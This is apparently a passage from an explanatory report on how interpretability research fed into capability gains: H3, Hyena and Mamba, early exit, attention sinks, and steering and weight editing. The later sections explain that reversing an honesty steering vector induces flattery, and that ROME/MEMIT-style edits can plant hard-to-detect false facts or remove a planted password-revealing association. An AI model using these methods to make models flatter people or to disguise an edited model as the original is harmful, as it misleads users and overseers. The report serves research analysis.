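| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They concluded from the failures that the older models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence.

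### H3: a delay, a memory and two multiplications

H3 supplies both abilities without attention. Like an attention head, it turns each token into a query Q, a key K and a value V. It then computes

output = Q ⊙ S_diag(S_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. S_shift and S_diag are both state space models of the fixed kind. The matrix A in S_shift moves everything in the state down by one place, so the layer can deliver each key one token late. S_diag works as a long-term memory, and in the simplest case it just adds up whatever it receives.

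Fu and colleagues prove that this can solve associative recall by giving each key its own head. On "a 2 c 4 b 3 c", the head for c has a K of 1 wherever the token is c and 0 elsewhere, so the delayed K is 1 at position 4, just after the first c. Multiplying the delayed K by V lets only the 4 through to the memory, which holds it from then on. Q is also 1 only where the token is c, so when c returns at position 7, the head outputs 4. The heads for a and b have stored their own values but output nothing, because their Q is 0 at that point.

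The delay does the job of the first attention head in the two-layer mechanism, and Fu and colleagues note that this head approximates a shift. A fixed state space model lacks the multiplications, which let one token determine what happens to another.

The researchers then tested whether success on the toy tasks carried over to ordinary text. They trained several models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens from a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures the error in predicting the next token. A model that had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens every time would have a perplexity of 20.

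| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers outperformed the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which scored barely above chance on the marker task, came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid when it was also given two attention layers. Solving the toy tasks therefore mattered a great deal for a model without attention but very little for the hybrids, which performed best.

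The larger experiments all used hybrids. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public text collection, while GPT-Neo, an openly available transformer of the same size, reached 5.7. The hybrid averaged 56.8% on a set of language-understanding tests, against 54.6% for GPT-Neo. These comparisons are less controlled than the one in the table because others had trained the transformers. With long prompts, a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Pure H3 did much worse. At 125 million parameters, it averaged 40.4% on the same language-understanding tests, against 50.8% for GPT-Neo and 53.9% for the hybrid.

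Interpretability accounts for only part of this progress. The paper also introduced FlashConv, a faster way to run the convolutions on graphics chips. Fu and colleagues call FlashConv critical for reaching billions of parameters, and it builds on Fourier-transform methods from the 1960s.

### Hyena and the step to much longer texts

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, extended H3 and dropped attention altogether. Hyena starts with the values v and alternates a convolution with a multiplication:

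z¹ = v

zⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ ⊙ (fⁿ ∗ zⁿ)

The xⁿ are further projections of the input, comparable to queries and keys, fⁿ is a filter, and ∗ is convolution. H3 is the special case with two rounds and filters from state space models. In Hyena, a small neural network generates each filter by taking a position in the text and returning the filter's value there, so the filter can be as long as the text without requiring more parameters.

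Poli and colleagues used a set of toy tasks to choose how to build the filters, most importantly harder versions of associative recall. With 30 symbols and a sequence of about 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for H3. At 64,000 tokens, Hyena scored 100% and a transformer 26.7%. The transformer's score understates its ability, because each model had only 2,000 training examples. Poli and colleagues say that transformers can solve the task at such lengths with enough examples, provided the sequence fits in memory. The task is also easier than its length suggests, because with so few symbols the same pair appears many times.

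On ordinary text, Hyena roughly matched transformers of the same size. With about 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, its perplexity on the Pile was 9.2, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer, and it used 18% fewer arithmetic operations. A smaller pair of models, with 125 and 153 million parameters, showed almost no saving. Hyena also uses chips less efficiently than attention does, so fewer operations did not necessarily mean less time. It overtook the best implementation of attention only at sequence lengths somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast.

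Poli and colleagues also report that models ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on the Pile. This finding is probably more useful to designers than Hyena itself, since it suggests that they can reject weak ideas before paying to train a language model.

Together AI later built StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines parts of Hyena and a transformer. Like the best versions of H3, it went back to using some attention. By the company's own assessment, its methods give better models than transformers at every training budget.

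### Mamba: an update that depends on the token

H3 and Hyena work around the fixed update by multiplying its inputs and outputs. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, changes the update itself. Dao had been one of the two lead authors of H3 and a co-author of Hyena. In simplified form, for one entry of the state, Mamba computes

h_t = e^(−aδ_t) h_(t−1) + δ_t B x_t

The number a is positive and fixed after training, but the network computes δ_t from each token. If a is 1 and δ_t is 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old content and the new token adds almost nothing. If δ_t is 3, the state keeps only 5% of its old content and the new token is added with three times its normal weight. The model can therefore learn to give "the" a small δ and an unfamiliar surname a large one, which it couldn't do if A and B were fixed.

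However, the weights then no longer depend on distance alone, so the convolution shortcut stops working. Gu and Dao replaced it with a procedure called a parallel scan, which still handles a whole text at once during training. In their tests, Mamba performed as well as an up-to-date transformer trained with the same amount of compute and was much more efficient to run. On a toy induction task, it also worked on sequences far longer than any it had trained on.

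Mamba's state still has a fixed size, so it cannot hold all of a long enough passage. If such a passage appears twice, the model will make mistakes on the second copy that a transformer could avoid. This is one reason later designs such as Griffin and Based combine a recurrent or similar layer with a small amount of exact attention.

### What the designers said they owed

In the H3 paper, Fu and colleagues write that studies of the mechanisms behind language models "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages." They cite Olsson and colleagues as the inspiration for both the toy tasks and their sketch of how attention solves associative recall.

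Poli and colleagues describe Hyena's tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The announcement on the blog of the Ermon Group, the lab of Hyena co-author Stefano Ermon, says the work would not have been possible without, among other things, "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The papers it cites for that research include Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition. The closest counterpart in Hyena is an addition task among the tests.

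These statements show that the designers used findings from interpretability, but not that they needed them. In the same blog sentence, they also credit earlier work on long-sequence models and on convolution filters. Fu and colleagues say they loosely modeled H3 on linear attention, an approximation of attention that requires less computation, and they compare H3's multiplications to the gates in recurrent networks from the 1990s. Associative recall also predates mechanistic interpretability of transformers. Researchers were using it to test recurrent networks by 2014, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Interpretability mainly contributed a reason to believe that this old test measures something important about language models.

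### The reaction among safety researchers

Magdalena Wache brought the case to the attention of many safety researchers in 2023 with *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 and Hyena. As far as Wache knew, the worry that interpretability might help capabilities had been mostly theoretical before this example. Wache did not think the two papers would bring advanced AI much closer and considered it unlikely that such an architecture would become the state of the art. But the papers showed there was truth in the argument that a better understanding of AI systems leads to more capable systems as well as safer ones.

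Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the modular addition paper, replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, he wrote, but to his knowledge none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept working at larger scale. He warned that because so few ideas of any kind keep working at larger scale, each case is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

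Another commenter in the discussion suggested why the finding had helped capabilities before it helped safety. Anthropic had set out to understand transformers in general, and anyone can use general knowledge. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and the problems they face are easier. The commenter thought that research aimed narrowly at a model's values would give capability researchers less to use. One reply was that exploratory work is more likely to help with unforeseen problems. Someone also argued that critics who think mechanistic interpretability has achieved little for safety should be just as sceptical about what it can do for capabilities.

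Chan returned to the subject in March 2024, after reading the Mamba paper. He noted that Gu and Dao also named interpretability as one of their inspirations, because it had made them think about what a fixed linear update cannot do. He still thought interpretability deserved only a small share of the credit, though he was not sure, because researchers had long studied how models handle toy tasks, and Gu and Dao had not used the specific measurements from Olsson and colleagues' paper. But he called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete capability externalities. He and Neel Nanda had previously argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he now found that argument substantially weaker.

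The two parts of Chan's view are compatible. Mamba was a better architecture than H3, which made it more likely that something from this line of research would reach a frontier model, but did not make interpretability a larger part of the research. One reader objected that state space models could well have reached the same point without any interpretability, and that "inspired by" does not measure how much interpretability contributed. Dividing the credit requires looking at the wider evidence on AI progress.

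### Did the new architectures learn induction?

If the designers had taken the mechanism from interpretability research, their models should contain something like it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) at Stanford checked this in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* by training small versions of seven architectures on associative recall. Their version of the task was far harder than the H3 paper's, with 8,192 symbols in the vocabulary instead of ten and 32 pairs in each text. Based, one of the seven, alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and its designers also used associative recall as a guide. DeltaNet is another alternative to full attention, and BaseConv is a simpler convolutional model.

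| Architecture | Probability given to the correct answer, largest models |
|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% |
| Based | 98.5% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% |
| H3 | 1.0% |

H3, which had scored 99.8% on its designers' own version of the test, failed almost completely. The proof that H3 can solve the task may hint at why. It gives every key its own head, which is practical for four keys but not for thousands. Fu and colleagues' vocabulary of ten was enough to show that their layer could in principle do associative recall, but too small to show how well it would handle the number of names, words and numbers in real text. Poli and colleagues had already suspected that small vocabularies hide such gaps, but they tested no more than 40 symbols.

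Arora and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. They changed the relevant key in the text so that the model could no longer find the answer. Then they restored the activation from the original run at a single position, just before the second layer. If restoring it at the value's position repairs the answer, the model must have stored the key there, as the first head does in the textbook mechanism.

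Attention and Based behaved this way. When the key was corrupted, the attention model gave the correct answer a probability of 4.8%, and restoring the value's position brought it back to 100%. The same repair had hardly any effect in Mamba, but restoring the final position, where the question is, brought the probability back to 90.3%. The information had already reached the end of the text by the second layer, so Mamba seemed to do everything in one layer, without induction.

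In each Mamba layer, a short convolution before the state space component mixes each token with the three before it. When Arora and colleagues removed this convolution, or narrowed it to cover only the current token, Mamba could not learn the task. A width of two tokens was enough for it to learn. In nearly all the versions that worked, the first layer's short convolution carried the key forward to the next key in the text, and the state space component only did the retrieval. This is an odd place to store the information, but Arora and colleagues count it as induction because the model still links key and value in one step and looks them up in another.

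They repeated the experiments on a task in which keys and values need not be adjacent, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". A short convolution that looks a fixed distance back is less suited to such sentences. Mamba did best of all the architectures on this task. When the researchers removed its short convolutions, it still reached 93.4% and used two layers in much the same way as attention, with the key stored at the value, although nobody had designed it to do so. Different architectures appear to learn some form of induction when the task requires it and their components allow it.

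In these results, H3 and Hyena, the architectures whose creators credited interpretability research most explicitly, are among the worst at the skill they took from it. Their creators borrowed a goal and a test for it, but the test was too easy, and a model could pass it without having a robust version of the mechanism. The idea of looking back a short distance has still lasted. Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a single layer of attention can learn induction if it has a convolution two tokens wide. H3's delay does a similar job, and Mamba and Based depend on short convolutions. This resemblance doesn't prove that Gu and Dao took the component from interpretability research.

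The experiments used small models and only artificial data, so a score of 1% does not invalidate H3's results on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues also note that in 2025 transformers with full attention were still the dominant architecture for language models, despite the many alternatives.

H3's designers had borrowed a task from interpretability to score their models. Arora and colleagues go further and propose that designers use interpretability methods directly to find out why one architecture succeeds where another fails. They call such evaluations "a useful tool for architecture design and analysis". Open Philanthropy, which had run the contest that Kross entered with a warning about this kind of research, helped fund their work.

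## How studies of large models made them cheaper to run and easier to train

The reader who doubted that state space models owed much to interpretability argued in the same comment that shallower studies of model internals can help capabilities more directly, especially by making models faster to run. Such studies usually show that some part of a model's computation has little effect on its output, and engineers then find a way to leave that part out. They seldom explain a complete circuit.

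### A readable guess in the middle layers

A transformer normally converts the residual stream into scores for its vocabulary only once, after the last layer. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried the same conversion after every layer of GPT-2 and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and W holds the embeddings of all the tokens, the method computes

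p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. The logit lens is named after these scores, which are called logits.

The earliest layers often gave nonsense, or a word of the right grammatical type. By the middle of the network there was usually a "pretty good guess", which later layers refined. Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed GPT-2 completing the word with "oreceptor" and only later with the correct "oregressive". Some correct answers appeared only in the last few layers, such as GPT-2's prediction of the second "plasma" in a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of the information in the activations. It also works badly on some models. On a test passage with one GPT-Neo model,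 it gave nothing readable before layer 21.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used the same conversion to study how MLPs change the guess. They wrote an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed vector, and the input determines its strength m. Many of these vectors, when converted into vocabulary scores, favour tokens with a common theme. For example, one in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The researchers also studied what they call saturation events, in which the model's eventual answer becomes the most likely token at some layer and remains so through every later layer.

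They therefore tried to predict saturation from the ten neurons with the largest contributions at each layer, and to stop the computation at that point. On a 16-layer model, this rule saved 3.2 layers per token on average and gave the same token as the full model 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did almost as well, saving 3.0 layers with 94.4% agreement. Knowing what the neurons do was enough to make a rule that worked, but gave little advantage over ordinary machine learning.

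### Stopping when the guess is good enough

Engineers call this shortcut early exit. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed it into CALM (*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*), a system for generating whole texts. After each layer, the software turns the activations into token probabilities and calculates a confidence score, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.04, the gap is 0.86, so the software would output "Paris" and skip the remaining layers. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.40, it would run the next layer.

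When the software skips layers for one token, the attention heads for later tokens lack activations they need. CALM fills the gap by copying the exit layer's activations to the layers above. To measure the harm this does, Schuster and colleagues ran a test in which the software was given the full model's answer in advance and stopped at the first layer that agreed with it. The model used an average of 1.53 of its 8 decoder layers, and its score for summarising news articles fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. No real system has the answer in advance, so this result shows how much computation could potentially be saved.

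To set CALM's threshold, the user first chooses a tolerance for how far the output may drift from the full model's. The software then tries lower and lower thresholds on sample prompts until a statistical test can no longer confirm, with 95% confidence, that the drift stays within that tolerance. The table gives the speedups for a fairly loose tolerance of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the confidence score | Summaries | Translation | Question answering |
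|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 2.57× | 2.83× | 1.88× |
| Small trained classifier | 2.04× | 2.00× | 1.11× |
| Similarity between successive layers | 1.01× | 1.55× | 1.68× |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the speedups from the first method fell to between 1.4 and 2.0 times. The method saves time but not necessarily computation, because it computes scores for the whole vocabulary after every layer. In summarization, this roughly doubled the decoder's arithmetic, but the system was still faster because chips can do much of that work in parallel.

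In a 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël cites CALM as an example of the logit lens helping capabilities instead of helping people detect deception, but concedes that the CALM paper only uses a very similar method and does not cite the logit lens. Schuster and colleagues do say that interpretability findings on saturation events partly motivated CALM. Geva and colleagues thank Schuster for feedback on their paper.

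But the method designed to detect saturation, the third in the table, often did worse than running the same number of layers for every token. CALM's architecture is closest to a 2020 translation model with early exits, and engineers had built early exits into other neural networks by 2016. Schuster and colleagues also trained every layer to predict the next token, so they did not depend on guesses already present in an ordinary model's intermediate layers. Interpretability research encouraged this work, but the engineers already had the idea and most of the components.

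Later research drew on interpretability more directly. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski and Schlank (2024) found that transformers determine the most likely token first, then the second most likely, and so on. They used this order to design a new exit rule, which they report gives a better balance of speed and quality than existing ones.

### Newer models leave less to skip

These savings may not last, because they depend on how developers train their models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers recent models could skip. Their software could compare each layer's scores with the model's final scores, and it stopped when the two were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than about five points.

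| Model | Released | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, so 4.69% for Llama 2 is one and a half layers per token, and 0.18% for Llama 3 is about one layer for every 17 tokens. The exception is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose scores come close to their final values early on.

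Wei and colleagues suggest that better training leaves fewer redundant layers. They checked copies of an open model, Pythia-12B, saved during training, and found that its middle layers became less like the final layer as training went on. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model to follow instructions had a similar effect. They could not test this explanation on most of the models because developers seldom publish training details.

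The test is also stricter than CALM's because it requires similar scores for the whole vocabulary, not just the same top token. None of the models in the table were trained specifically for early exit, and such training can improve the results. The figures therefore don't rule out useful savings in new models, but engineers can no longer expect them from one trained in the ordinary way. Wei and colleagues see more promise in large models, particularly those above 20 billion parameters.

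### Where attention goes when nothing matches

Another observation concerns the memory a model needs for long texts. An attention head uses softmax to turn its match scores into weights, so the weights always sum to one, even if no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head looks at 1,000 tokens and all of them score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds an average of 1,000 irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token scores 10 instead, its weight is

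e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) = 22,026 / 23,025 ≈ 0.96

If the first of 1,000 tokens receives 96% of a head's attention, the other 999 share the remaining 4%. If the first token's value is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. A token that absorbs unneeded attention in this way is called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) argues that models use the first few tokens as sinks because almost every later token can attend to them.

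Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots to handle conversations of any length. Keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens limits memory use, but models fail as soon as the software discards the first tokens. In the example above, deleting the first token would make the weight of every other token 23 times as large. The researchers examined the attention weights of Llama 2 7B and found that heads above the bottom two layers concentrated on the first token. They then tested three ways of filling a memory of 1,024 tokens while Llama 2 13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens.

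| What the software keeps | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks work nearly as well as the original words, so these tokens matter because of their position, not their meaning. Losing them harms some models more than others. With a 2,048-token memory, Falcon 7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without them. The resulting system, StreamingLLM, needs no further training and kept several models stable over texts of four million tokens. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the best alternative that worked, which recomputes the keys and values of all recent tokens for each new token.

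The memory saving for Llama 2 13B is easy to work out. The model has 40 layers, and in each layer the key and the value of a token contain 5,120 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token needs

2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 = 819,200 bytes

Keeping all 65,000 tokens would take about 53 gigabytes, twice as much as the model's weights, while keeping 1,024 takes 0.84 gigabytes however long the text becomes.

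However, the model can no longer use what the software has discarded. If someone mentions a name on the first page and asks for it 50,000 tokens later, StreamingLLM can't retrieve it. Xiao and colleagues say that their method does not increase how much text a model can use.

The researchers discovered attention sinks on their own while trying to solve an engineering problem, and the related work they mention is about compressing models, not safety. Their work was still interpretability research, because they inspected the model's internals, proposed an explanation and tested it by changing the input. Engineers will evidently do this kind of research on their own when they expect it to be useful.

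### Designing models around the sink

If models use the first tokens as a sink only because softmax forces them to put their attention somewhere, developers can give them a better place for it. One proposal, from 2023, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

If 1,000 tokens all score −10, ordinary softmax still gives them weights that add up to 1. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the weights add up to only about 0.04.

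Xiao and colleagues trained three models of 160 million parameters to compare this modified softmax with ordinary softmax and with a special sink token at the start of every training text. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49 when the software kept one initial token, and needed two to reach 18.05. The model with the sink token reached 18.01 when the software kept only that token. The model with the modified softmax still needed several initial tokens. The sink token made memory easier to manage, but it did not make the model noticeably better at predicting text.

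OpenAI adopted a related design in gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Each attention head has a learned number b, and e^b replaces the 1 in the denominator, so training can adjust how easily each head can give almost no weight to any of the text. OpenAI acknowledged this line of research in its documentation, which compares the feature to both attention sinks and the modified softmax. OpenAI has not published the architecture of its most capable models, which do not include gpt-oss.

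In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team tried to remove the need for a sink by adding a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token. When a head has nothing to contribute, the gate can reduce its output to near zero, so the head doesn't need to direct its attention to the first token. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The team also reported that training was more stable and tolerated higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step. The models with gates predicted text better and handled very long inputs better. Alibaba then used such gates in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025.

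The Qwen team chose the gate by training models with about 30 variants and comparing the results, rather than deriving it from a theory of attention sinks. It then examined the models' internals to explain why the best variant worked. The explanation gave the team another reason to use the gate, and may help others decide when to copy it. But a developer with enough compute for all those training runs might well have chosen the same design without the explanation.

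### Retrieval heads and silent neurons

StreamingLLM treats all attention heads alike, although they don't all do the same job. In 2024 researchers hid a sentence in a long text and recorded which heads attended to each of its words as the model repeated them. Fewer than 5% of the heads, called retrieval heads, did this regularly. When the researchers switched them off, models often failed to find the sentence and made something up. Switching off the same number of other heads did much less damage. Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, since both attend to earlier text in order to copy from it.

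DuoAttention, a system from the same year, uses this division of labour to save memory. Heads that matter for retrieval keep the keys and values of the entire text, and the others keep only a sink and the recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM. If a quarter of the heads in Llama 2 13B kept all 65,000 tokens and the rest kept 1,024, the memory needed would be

0.25 × 53 + 0.75 × 0.84 ≈ 14 gigabytes

This is just over a quarter of the full 53 gigabytes, and the model could still look up the name from the first page. DuoAttention reports smaller savings, of up to 2.55 times for models of this type and 1.67 times for newer models, whose heads already share keys and values in groups.

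Here the connection to interpretability is close. StreamingLLM and DuoAttention have the same lead author, who also co-authored the study that identified retrieval heads. The DuoAttention team learned from that study that only a few heads might need the whole text. To find these heads, the team ran a separate optimisation instead of simply reusing the study's list. It gave each head an adjustable setting and used artificial texts with hidden passcodes to learn which ones needed the whole text.

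Computation can be skipped in MLPs in a similar way. In the sum that Geva and colleagues use, a neuron whose strength m is zero contributes nothing, so its term doesn't need to be computed, nor its weights loaded from memory. If only 300 of an MLP's 3,000 neurons are active for a given token, the other 2,700 can be skipped. Having so few active neurons is called activation sparsity. It is hard to know which neurons will be active without computing them all.

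Deja Vu, a system from 2023, uses small networks to predict from the current activations which neurons and attention heads the next layers will need. On OPT-175B, a model of roughly GPT-3's size, it more than halved the time per token compared with a leading software library, with little or no loss of accuracy. The work included its own measurements of sparsity and did not require knowing what any neuron represents. The method suits OPT because OPT's MLPs set negative values to exactly zero. Many later models use smoother functions that rarely produce an exact zero, so their developers would have to train for sparsity or accept some error. Mixture-of-experts models, which predate Deja Vu, get a similar saving by design.

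### When lower cost becomes new ability

Early exit, StreamingLLM and Deja Vu are meant to reproduce the full model's output with less computation. At best they match it, so they don't directly enable a model to do anything new, but they let an operator serve more people with the same chips. For example, an 80-gigabyte chip running Llama 2 13B, whose weights take up 26 gigabytes, has room for one 65,000-token conversation with a full memory, or about 64 conversations with StreamingLLM's smaller memory. If people can misuse a model, running it more cheaply can still increase the total harm.

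Reducing the memory a model uses makes new tasks possible when a lack of memory was the obstacle. If three-quarters of the heads need only a short memory, the same chip has room for a text of about 260,000 tokens instead of 66,000. A model trained to handle texts that long could then answer questions about documents that previously did not fit. This applies to DuoAttention but not to StreamingLLM, which discards the text.

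Operators can also use the savings to make more attempts at each problem. A model that runs three times as fast can try a problem three times in the time one attempt used to take. This helps most when correct answers are easy to recognise, as with a computer program that has to pass a set of tests. It helps much less with an essay or a medical opinion, where choosing the best of three answers may be as hard as writing one.

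Changes to training affect ability more directly, because a developer who gets better results from the same amount of computation immediately has a better model. Qwen's gate is the clearest example and comes closest to what Kross warned about, since it makes capable models easier to train. Its designers found it largely by trial and error, and it did not come from safety research.

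## How steering and editing can raise the abilities of existing models

Steering and editing change a finished model with little or no further training, so they are a good test of Kross's second claim, that interpretability work on large models can make systems already in use more dangerous.

### Adding a direction, and reversing it

To build steering vectors for different traits, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the trait. They ran the model on each question with each answer, recorded the residual stream at the answer's position in one layer, and averaged the differences:

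v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the trait, a⁻ is the activation for the other answer, and n is the number of pairs. When the model answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of v at the same layer:

h → h + λv

Activations of just two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the trait is honesty, and there are two pairs.

| Pair | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Difference |
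|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |

The average difference is v = (3, 1). Suppose a new question produces the activation (1, 2), and the later layers compute an honesty score by subtracting the second number from the first. The score is −1, so the model gives a flattering answer. Adding v (λ = 1) changes the activation to (4, 3) and raises the score to 1, so the model answers honestly. Subtracting v (λ = −1) changes the activation to (−2, 1) and lowers the score to −3, which makes the answer more flattering.

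Each unit of λ moves the score by 2 in this example. The later layers of a real model are less regular, so Tan and colleagues tried seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They tried every layer and chose the best one, which was nearly the same for most traits (layer 13 in Llama 2 7B).

Anyone who publishes a working vector for honesty has therefore also published one for flattery. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. This counts against Kross's rules of thumb, which treat a steering mechanism as less dangerous. A steering vector does increase control, but it gives that control to whoever runs the model. However, the flattering model in the example has no more knowledge than the honest one.

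### Changing a stored fact

A steering vector works only while the software keeps adding it to the model's activations. Factual editing changes the weights, so the change remains in every copy of the edited model. The best-known editing methods are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023).

ROME begins by looking for the place where a model stores a fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", researchers first run the model normally and save its activations. They then add noise to the embeddings until the model no longer answers "Paris", and restore the saved output of one MLP at a time. If restoring a particular MLP does most to bring "Paris" back, ROME edits that one. It adds a simple matrix to the MLP's output weights W:

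W → W + ukᵀ

For an input x, the edit changes the output by u multiplied by k·x. If k is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the output changes by (0, 6) for the input (3, 0) and doesn't change for (0, 5). The edit therefore affects inputs that resemble k, which here represents the tower, and ideally no others. MEMIT extends the approach to many facts at once.

The same procedure can update a fact, such as the name of a prime minister, or insert a false one, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could use editing protectively, to remove a planted association that makes a model reveal a password. They also warn that as editing becomes more precise, planted falsehoods become harder to detect. Early methods, including ROME and MEMIT, noticeably damaged unrelated abilities, which might have revealed an edit, but newer ones such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit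 cause much less damage.

Editing does little to raise a model's general ability, because anyone who knows the correct fact could put it in the prompt. The more serious danger is that someone could edit a model and pass it off as the original. Barez and colleagues classify planting false information through editing as a current risk, although the attacks they describe are hypothetical.

### Reasoning that the base model already had

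Better evidence that steering can raise measured ability comes from mathematics. Developers train base models further to make "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied whether this training teaches new ways of reasoning or mostly teaches the model when to use ways it already has.

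The researchers first averaged a thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained sparse autoencoders on these averages. The autoencoders they selected had only 5 to 15 features, each representing a kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach. They then trained a steering vector for each feature that made the base model more likely to take that kind of step.

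Finally, they had the base model solve problems while the thinking model ran alongside. The software used the next token if both models agreed on it. Otherwise, it identified the kind of step from the thinking model's activations and added the matching vector to the base model, at a strength set by a small trained network. The base model then chose the token.

If the base model scores 69.5%, the steered model 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, steering has recovered

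(95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5) ≈ 94%

of the gap. These are the results for one 32-billion-parameter pair on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On MATH500, which is harder, the same base model gave very different results depending on which thinking model it was paired with.

| Thinking model built on Qwen2.5-32B | Further training | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
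| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The four models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, had an average recovery of about 76% across three sets of mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but their detailed results give that average only if QwQ is included. The four models trained purely by imitation average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it could already perform, while imitation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figures could instead mean that their steering vectors were not good enough.

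The gains depend on which vectors are applied at which kinds of step. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. When random directions of the same size replaced the trained vectors, the steered models did worse than the base models. When the trained vectors were applied at the wrong kinds of step, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the method steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

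However, this is not yet a way to get a better model. The method needs the thinking model at every token to determine where to steer and towards which kind of step. Someone who has that model can get better answers with less computation by using it directly. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the researchers say their categories are biased towards it.

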